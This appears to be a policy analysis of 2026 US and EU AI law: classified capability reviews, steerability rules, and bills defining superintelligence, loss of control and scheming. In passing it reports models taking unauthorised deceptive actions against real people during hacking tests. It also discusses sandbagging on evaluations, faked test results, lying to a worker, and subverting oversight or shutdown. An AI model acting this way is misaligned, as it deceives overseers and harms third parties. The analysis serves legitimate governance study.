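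The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The centre is on the left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also wrote of a "de facto licensing regime". The centre goes too far in calling the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, since the bar on licensing covers only section 3, but it is right about the practical effect. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hesitate to decline a review, so where the secret threshold lies matters even though no one is legally required to submit a model.

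### What followed the August deadline

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete. The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House also withheld the framework, although it is unclassified. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

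The next day, staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the framework at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. In the Yicai article *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) was less sure that anything was settled, because participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The government has published no list of participants. Semafor noted that companies that weren't invited had to consider joining a scheme whose terms they had not seen.

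The closest thing to a public definition is a leak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework describes a covered frontier model as one that:

- is closed-source;
- has state-of-the-art capabilities;
- poses national security risks.

The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. What counts as "state-of-the-art" changes as models improve, as with the EU's "most advanced" models. "National security risks" covers more than the cyber capabilities in the order. It isn't clear how these terms relate to the classified threshold, or which prevails if they conflict.

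The order does not contain the condition that a model be closed-source. That condition excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One practical argument for it is that the NSA can download an open model and test it without the developer's help, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so testing *before* release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed products that seemed to have government approval.

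In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right called for the release of the White House AI framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that the government should review models but object to a confidential process. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

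Officials also told the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Secret questions and a secret line

A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than Biden's count of training operations. Under the new order, a small model can be covered if it is very good at breaking into servers, and a model isn't covered just because it is huge. The threshold also won't become outdated as algorithms improve.

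Companies cannot know in advance whether a model will be covered, because nobody can measure how well it hacks until it exists. Even then, the developer may not know the threshold, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Biden's rule made reporting compulsory, but it was easier on companies in this respect because they knew the numerical threshold.

A capability test can also produce a wrong result. A model that fails a task on its own may succeed with better tools or more attempts, or it may detect the test and deliberately do badly. Researchers routinely find such faults in published benchmarks, but only people with security clearance can look for them in a classified one.

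There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Once they are online, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. A company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail tasks it knew about. Publishing realistic hacking tasks may also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

These reasons don't justify keeping the approximate threshold secret. The NSA could describe it by how long a human expert would need to do the same tasks, as METR's template does, without revealing any test questions. Companies already publish hacking scores when they launch new models, which weakens the possible objection that this description would tell foreign governments what the best American models can do.

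The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check on the tests that would leave them classified, so the public still wouldn't know where the threshold was. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Their assessments would make errors in the tests less likely to go unnoticed. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

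### What a hacking test leaves out

Trump's order keeps only one of the three dangers named in Biden's definition, cyberattack. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. The leaked phrase "national security risks" might cover such a model, but the framework would then apply a wider test than the order describes.

Loss of control is a less clear-cut case. A model usually needs some hacking skill to break out of a secure test environment, so a test of that skill measures part of the danger, but not whether the model tends to use the skill without being told to.

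Nolan reports an example from July. While testing models for hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The conditions were unusual because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Still, a benchmark score could have shown only that the models were able to attack outsiders, not that they would turn from the test environment to real targets. Researchers don't fully understand why they did.

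The timing of the review leaves another gap. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, so a company might use a powerful model internally for months before the government saw it. According to Axios, the framework would limit employees' access during the 30-day review, but this limit would come late if the company were already using the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by allies of Trump, wants disclosure requirements to cover systems that reach the level set by the classified benchmark at any stage of development.

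### "Steerable, and controllable"

Three days after signing the order, Trump set a much broader standard for the government's own AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Any AI they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum, unlike the order, defines its terms.

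**Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This is close to alignment with the intentions of whoever sets the objectives. It leaves out human values, although a separate requirement that systems operate in accordance with the law partly covers them. The word "internal" makes the definition harder to meet. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would look steerable even though nobody had shaped its internal behaviour as intended, and proving the difference requires more than observing what the model does. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on steerability, which is sensible because no established test could show whether a system is steerable.

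**Controllability** means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. Like the EU code's definition of loss of control, it concerns what people can do to a system, but the code is more specific and mentions shutting a model down.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tried to stop the Defense Department from using its model Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association. Commanders have an obvious interest in the requirement, but it might prevent the engineers who best understand a model from intervening quickly if it began to misbehave in the field.

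Agencies can enforce these requirements through their contracts, and must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. No equivalent applies to models released to the public. Suppose a developer submits a model under the executive order, the NSA finds that it hacks extremely well, and the developer's own tests show that it often ignores instructions to stop. The memorandum would give the army a reason to refuse the model, but under the order the developer could still release it to a community bank after 30 days.

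## Where "alignment", "AGI" and "superintelligence" appear in enacted law

Lawmakers have mostly described the dangers of advanced AI in their own words, such as "evading the control" of a developer. The terms "alignment", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" do appear in enacted AI law, contrary to a common claim. But they appear rarely, and the passages that use them have less legal effect than their wording suggests.

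| Term | Where it appears | Meaning there | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "alignment" | EU AI Act, Annex XI | One way of adapting a model | Binding: providers of models with systemic risk must describe it "where applicable" |
| "alignment" | EU AI Act, recital 110 | A match with "human intent" | Guides interpretation but creates no duty |
| "artificial general intelligence" | US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1535 | Undefined | Binding on the Defense Department, which must study it and plan for it |
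| "Super Intelligence" | US Executive Order 14434 | Anything that federal law defines as AI | Binding on how agencies write; the next president can cancel it |
| "superintelligence", for AI far beyond human ability | None found | None | None |

The table covers the EU AI Act, the American federal texts it lists, and the central definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. Those definitions use none of these words. The table does not cover the rest of the US Code or the laws of China, South Korea and Japan. It is therefore enough to disprove the claim that the words are absent from enacted law, but not to show how rare they are worldwide.

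### Alignment as something a company does

The European Union's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)* lists what providers of general-purpose models must document. Its second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires providers to describe their adversarial testing and any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

The annex treats alignment as work that engineers do on a model, much like fine-tuning, whereas safety researchers usually treat it as a property that a model may or may not have. A provider that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and documents the method in detail has satisfied this item, even if the chatbot later deceives its testers. Another item requires evaluation results, which might show such a failure, but the annex doesn't specify any test of alignment.

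An item in the first section, which also applies to less advanced models, comes closer to what researchers mean. The provider must explain "what the model is designed to optimise for". An official who knows the intended goal can at least compare the model's behaviour with it, but the answer may not help much. A developer could truthfully reply that it trained the model to predict text and then to earn high ratings from human reviewers, which reveals little about what the model will do when nobody is rating it.

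The word "alignment" has also reached American military policy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026) contrasts this with the more cautious provisions that Congress had just enacted. As a policy document, the strategy can't override those provisions. Its sentence about alignment also doesn't specify what should be aligned with what.

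### How the AGI committee lost its name

Section 1535 began as a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31, 2025. The bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials. It defined AGI as AI systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. Kraus found the same definition in an earlier version of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the US military.

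House and Senate negotiators then changed the name to "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and deleted the definition. The section became law on December 18, 2025. It is clearly based on Rounds's bill, with almost the same membership list, the same deadlines and the same unusual research topics, including neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain).

The enacted text, U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), still uses "artificial general intelligence" four times. For example, the committee must form a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" it and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an older law and keeps Rounds's definition of "innovation ecosystem", a term unlikely to be disputed in court.

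Elsewhere the negotiators replaced AGI with a different category. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, but the enacted section requires one for "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence". EU law already classes the models behind ordinary chatbots as general-purpose, whereas AGI usually means something much more capable. *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), paraphrases this part of the section as being about "advanced AI and AGI". If specialists in AI law can read "general purpose" as AGI, Pentagon officials may do so too.

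Removing "AGI" from the committee's name did not make the section weaker on safety. Rounds's bill had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" and for ways to pay for adoption, such as loan guarantees. The final version drops the financing and adds technical guardrails against misuse. It also requires the committee to assess the "capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", a subject close to loss of control.

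### What an undefined term can safely do

DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported on the compromise text and had to borrow a definition of AGI from IBM. IBM's definition requires AGI to match or exceed people "across any task". Rounds's definition had required this only for "most cognitive tasks", and Kraus describes AGI as able to automate most jobs that require human thinking. A system that excels at writing software and legal briefs but can't reliably read a wiring diagram could meet Rounds's definition but not IBM's.

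This uncertainty does limited harm when the law requires only planning. The committee can choose a working definition, state it in its report and revise it when it no longer fits new models. It breaks no law by studying a system that turns out not to be AGI. Planning should also start before the technology arrives, which is presumably why Congress included systems that "approach" AGI. A strict definition might have led the committee to ignore a dangerous system that fell just short of it.

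If Congress made it a crime to develop AGI but left the term undefined, an engineer about to start a training run would have to guess which definition a prosecutor would use and whether the finished model would meet it. The test could be matching people at most tasks, at every task or in most jobs. The Supreme Court's 1926 rule against laws whose meaning people must guess at is aimed at this kind of statute. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a prosecution might fail even against a company that Congress meant the ban to cover.

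An undefined term causes less trouble in a reporting duty than in a ban. California's SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but a company unsure whether an incident qualifies can protect itself by reporting it. If a law banned building AGI without defining the term, a company in doubt could protect itself only by abandoning the project.

Vague wording is a problem even in planning, because it makes it harder for Congress to tell whether officials have done the work. Basumallik and colleagues see this problem in a neighbouring section, which requires the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for AI without defining them. They accept that detailed standards in a statute could quickly become outdated, but wanted more guidance on what officials should consider.

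Section 1535 requires even less procedure. The committee must meet every three months and publish the unclassified part of its report, which is due by January 31, 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to set it up, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so. The committee may exist anyway, because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans.

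Congress can revisit the definition in any later defence act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the 2027 bill by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words.

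In the order, "superintelligence" covers anything that meets the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the word a meaning much closer to its usual one: AI agents that can "generally outperform humans" in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities.

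Trump chose the term "super intelligence" for how it sounds. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology seem fake. He then held a poll on his social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other officials. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

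The new name doesn't change which systems federal law covers, but it could cause confusion. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. A contractor may have to work out that "SI" in a new tender means the same as "AI" in the statute behind it. If Congress ever wants to regulate superintelligence in Kolt's sense, agencies will already be using the word for office software.

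The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing one. A narrower definition could make the word useful again. Until Congress acts, the statutory definition of AI will keep referring to objectives that humans have defined, which poorly fits a system that has acquired goals nobody gave it. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system fits such a system better because it covers "explicit or implicit objectives".

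### Why the words are so scarce

The best-supported explanation for the absence of "alignment" is that drafters prefer to regulate conduct and harm. SB 1047's clause on autonomous crime avoided the question of what a model intended, and SB 53 describes a model that deceives its developer but doesn't call the model misaligned. Legislators also copy one another. New York and Illinois took their central definitions from California, so the word's absence from all three states' laws is closer to one drafting decision than to three independent ones.

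The lack of an agreed test is also a good explanation, at least for duties on companies. A developer can count training operations, but it has no accepted way to show that a model is aligned, and the same system could be AGI under one definition and not under another. Still, legislators have enacted other terms that are hard to test, including "systemic risk" and "material" risk. The lack of a test also can't account for the deletion in section 1535, where Congress already had a definition and needed no test.

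Some evidence suggests that officials feared sounding speculative. NTIA had called the evasion of human control speculative, and a trade group had said the same of SB 1047's harms. "AI Futures" may have seemed a safer name for a Pentagon committee than "Artificial General Intelligence". But neither text gives a reason for the change, and negotiators embarrassed by AGI would have been unlikely to leave the term in the section four times. After September 2026, such a fear is less plausible in Washington, where the president has ordered agencies to put "super intelligence" on their websites.

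The evidence that industry lobbying removed the words is weak. Companies did lobby, and Duquesne Law attributes the veto of SB 1047 to "harsh pushback from Big Tech lobbyists", but their recorded complaints were about heavy-handed duties. The first draft of SB 1047 already defined its dangers by capability and harm, so the amendments Anthropic later sought can't explain that choice. In the EU, large American companies pressed for a code focused on extreme dangers, which brought more of the safety vocabulary into it. Lobbyists may have objected to particular words in private, but there is no public record of it.

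### Whether the omission leaves the law blind

People who think misalignment is the main danger from AI see the scarcity of these words as a sign of a worse problem, which is that regulators relying on measures like deaths, dollars or hacking scores might miss a misaligned system. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until its overseers could no longer stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face lends this argument some support, since California did not count it as a reportable incident.

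Adding these terms to a law would not necessarily make it require safer AI. Annex XI contains "alignment", but a provider can comply without showing that its model is aligned. Executive Order 14434 contains "Super Intelligence" but imposes no safety duty. California's rule on deception uses neither word, yet it could require a company to report a scheming model before anyone is hurt.

The critics are right, however, that no provision in the table requires a developer to show that its model pursues the intended goals. The EU's code of practice comes closest by listing misalignment as a source of risk that companies should consider, but signing the code is voluntary.

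Kolt expects AI agents to become subjects of the law in practice, because they will make consequential decisions and act in the world with little human oversight. The laws in force instead place duties on companies and officials. A fine gives a company a reason to correct its model, but it does not help if the company can no longer do so.

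## Two bills that define superintelligence and loss of control

Two bills in Congress define superintelligence and loss of control, terms that most enacted laws avoid. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence and imprison people who build it. Their definitions of superintelligence are similar, but one that works for a testing programme may be far too loose for a criminal law.

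### What Hawley and Blumenthal mean by superintelligence

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone can "easily" modify to have them:

- it can work autonomously "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives;
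- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
- it may be able to change how it works and so "plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", at grave and unprecedented risk to humanity.

The bill sets a low bar for superintelligence. The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, but under the bill an AI only has to match people. The bill also doesn't specify which people, and a model that matches the average adult at most tasks is much weaker than one that matches the best specialist in each.

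The self-modification condition is easier to meet than it looks because it requires only a possibility that depends on another possibility. A coding agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions arguably meets it, unless a court gives significant weight to the words about unprecedented risks. Agents also already work alone for long periods. Human-level performance across most tasks is therefore the condition most likely to separate today's products from the bill's definition of superintelligence.

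The definition of superintelligence has little effect on companies, whose duties apply to any "advanced" system, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It matters mainly for officials, who would have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

### A spam filter out of control

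Under S. 2938, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators established;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended;
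- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario isn't limited to advanced systems. Suppose an office manager sets an AI spam filter to deliver every email from the firm's accountant, and the filter sends one of the accountant's invoices to the junk folder. The filter has behaved "contrary to its instruction" and broken its operator's rule, so this counts as a loss-of-control scenario, even though the manager can retrieve the invoice and switch the filter off.

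The drafters attached the condition about harm only to the last item in the list, although they could easily have applied it to the whole list. A defender of the bill could argue that the word "otherwise" in the last item suggests that the earlier items also concern behaviour harmful to humanity, and American courts sometimes interpret the items in a list in light of one another. The EU code of practice avoids the difficulty because it defines loss of control by whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

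The list also covers misuse. If a criminal gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the chatbot has deviated from its designers' rules, even though it is doing what its user wants.

The item about unintended goals is close to a definition of misalignment, but it fits badly with the bill's definition of AI. That definition, like the one in existing federal law, refers to "human-defined objectives", so a lawyer could argue that a system with goals of its own is not AI under the bill.

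### Scheming without a motive

The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding "true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

AI safety researchers use "scheming" for deception that serves a system's own goals. The bill leaves out that motive, which makes the term easier to apply, because an evaluator could compare an agent's activity log with what the agent told its operators. The words "to deceive" still imply some purpose, so the evaluator would have to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Hidden capabilities are easier to detect than hidden objectives. A tester can give a model the same exam with and without a reason to fail and compare the scores. To show that a model is hiding its "true" objectives, the tester would need some idea of what they are.

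S. 2938 sets no minimum level of seriousness for scheming, so a coding agent that fakes a test result to finish a job qualifies. Under California's SB 53, the developer could plausibly decide not to report it. S. 2938 also counts deception in experiments designed to provoke it, which SB 53 excludes. Including them makes sense for a testing programme, since such experiments are one of the main ways to find out whether a model will deceive its overseers.

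### Tests that no model can fail

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would offer classified testing, including attacks by expert red teams. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. They could not release an advanced system unless they complied.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a company that took part and answered every request could release a model even if the testers had caught it scheming. This limits the damage the broad definitions do. Testers could report a misfiled invoice and a disabled monitor under the same heading without penalising anyone.

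The breadth of the definitions still causes problems. The programme is supposed to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. If the definition of loss of control is read literally, the chance of some such scenario is close to 100% for every model, so the figure would not help Congress compare them. Testers would need their own scale of severity. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. If Congress copied the definitions into a licensing law, a company might lose its licence over an ordinary bug.

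A company that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. The ban on release also covers open-source models, and it is unclear when the daily fine would stop for a model that people have already downloaded.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team that gives its author's own views, welcomes the bill's focus on loss of control and scheming. It expresses hope that compulsory testing will prepare the government for stronger measures, but objects that the bill requires no disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. This objection is only partly right, because the bill counts anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system as a developer, which arguably lets officials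 demand information that early. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bar on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could run a dangerous model internally for months without breaching it.

### "Match" or "exceed"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that meets either of two criteria. The first covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI that could disempower humanity.

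Much of this wording also appears in S. 2938, an earlier bill. Both bills contain the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The phrase about easy modification goes back to Biden's 2023 executive order, but the wording "can easily be modified to exhibit" follows S. 2938. Sanders and Casar probably drew on S. 2938 or on a source that both bills shared. Their bill omits S. 2938's requirements about autonomy and self-modification, so human-level performance alone could make a system illegal.

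Accounts of the ban differ on whether AI must outdo people or only equal them. On the day of the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". After the bill's release, an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described one that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. Both reports paraphrase the definition, so the sponsors may have tightened it before introducing the bill, or the journalists may have simplified it.

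The verb in the definition determines whether the ban covers AGI. Suppose a model does legal research, accounting, programming and medical diagnosis about as well as a competent professional, but no better. Building it could be a crime if the law uses "match or exceed", but if the law uses only "exceed", the model is lawful until it improves. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses AGI, so "exceed" is closer to normal usage.

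Even with the word "exceed", a very small difference in performance could decide whether someone has committed a crime. If professionals average 70% on an exam and a model scores 71%, the difference may be chance. The range of tasks also matters, since four professions could be "a broad range" without being "most" domains.

A prosecutor relying on the summary's wording would have a plausible case against the developer of one of today's leading models, which already match trained people at programming, translation and many professional exams. The developer could reply that these models still make mistakes a child would not make on simple visual tasks, and that being right most of the time doesn't match a person who is nearly always right. The prosecutor's case would be weaker under wording that used "exceed" and "most".

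### The precursor ban

A prosecutor might not need to prove that a system is superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Unlike S. 2938, the ban covers internal use.

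The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the models that leading companies already sell. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

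A company could argue that automating the "process" of AI research means automating all of it, which current models can't do. That argument would not help with "greatly accelerate", and there is no similar argument for deception. If the capacity to deceive humans is enough, GPT-4 showed it in 2023 when it lied to the TaskRabbit worker. So the precursor ban would very probably cover current models, whichever verb the definition of superintelligence contains.

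The word "possess" extends the ban beyond developers to anyone who keeps a copy of a model, such as a university or a hobbyist who has downloaded one. An exemption for licensed research would protect people who study these characteristics in order to remove them.

Regulating precursors makes sense because, if superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, a law that applies only once it exists would come too late. Each precursor is also easier to test for than superintelligence. But a ban on any system with a precursor treats the ability to bluff in a card game the same as the ability to guide someone through making a nerve agent, although they call for different responses. Measurable levels, like those the EU code requires companies to define, would let the law distinguish between them.

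### How to prove that an AI could disempower humanity

The other definition of superintelligence covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Fortune and Stan report that the introduced version also mentions humanity's destruction. As in Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, only the system's ability counts, so no one has to show that it has such a goal.

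Nobody can run the test, so a prosecutor would have to build the case from evidence about separate abilities. Evaluators could measure whether a model can break into well-defended networks, copy itself to new servers, earn money and manipulate people over long periods. Experts would have to testify that these abilities together satisfy the test. Other experts would disagree, and a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt about an event that has never happened.

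The answer would also depend on the rest of the world. An unchanged model might be able to seize critical systems in March but not in June, after engineers had repaired the flaws it relied on.

The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. "Undermining" is much weaker than "overthrowing". A model that could run a convincing disinformation campaign might undermine a government without disempowering humanity. A court would probably read the phrase in light of the surrounding words, but a developer facing prison would not want to rely on that.

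A regulator would have an easier task than a prosecutor because it could set and enforce capability limits well short of disempowerment. The bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence could in principle do this, with advice from a board of experts.

### The pause and the penalties

Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the level at which the EU starts to presume systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

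This part of the bill would be far easier to enforce than the ban, because an inspector could count training operations without deciding what superintelligence is. It would also cover large but harmless models. The pause has no fixed end date, so a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong it indefinitely.

Individuals who violated the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves a company or revokes its right to operate. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a lawful product could be destroyed if it were mistakenly found to be superintelligence.

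According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, and recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that performs below human level, and a stranger discovers a cheap way to raise it above that level. The company never built a superhuman system, but someone could "easily" modify its model into one. If its engineers had discussed that possibility and released the model anyway, a prosecutor could call that reckless. Uncertainty about what counts as easy modification affected a reporting category in Biden's order, but here it could decide whether an engineer goes to prison.

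### What campaigners have proposed

Campaigners against superintelligence have also drafted legal texts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for MIRI's governance team, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could continue without catastrophic risks. The treaty resembles the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill more than the permanent ban, because it aims to stop progress before anyone has to decide whether a finished system is superintelligent.

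Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

Sanders and Casar argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Sanders's Senate office quotes earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and cites incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential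 catastrophe for humanity".

Before the bill's text was public, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific advances and higher productivity (ITIF, 2026). Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer for specialised medical systems, but it is less convincing for general models, because a model that speeds up drug research may well be able to speed up AI research too.

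The magazine Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. Laws against possessing explosives do the same, and there may be no alternative when the danger is irreversible. The stronger objection is that the bill leaves engineers to guess which models are illegal, whereas people can recognise explosives. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' fears, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

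Neither bill is close to passing. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Fortune described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

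In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and he suggested that some Republicans might support it. Reason points out that the term appears only once in the current bill and is never defined there. Drafters of the new bill would have to decide how much of the work AI must do before the improvement counts as recursive, since engineers already use AI to write code for the next model.

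## "Safety" and "security" in the names of institutes and laws

Governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of several public bodies that test advanced AI. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name too. A name suggests which dangers a government wants a body to work on, though it creates no legal duty. Some critics feared that governments would no longer want these bodies to work on misalignment.

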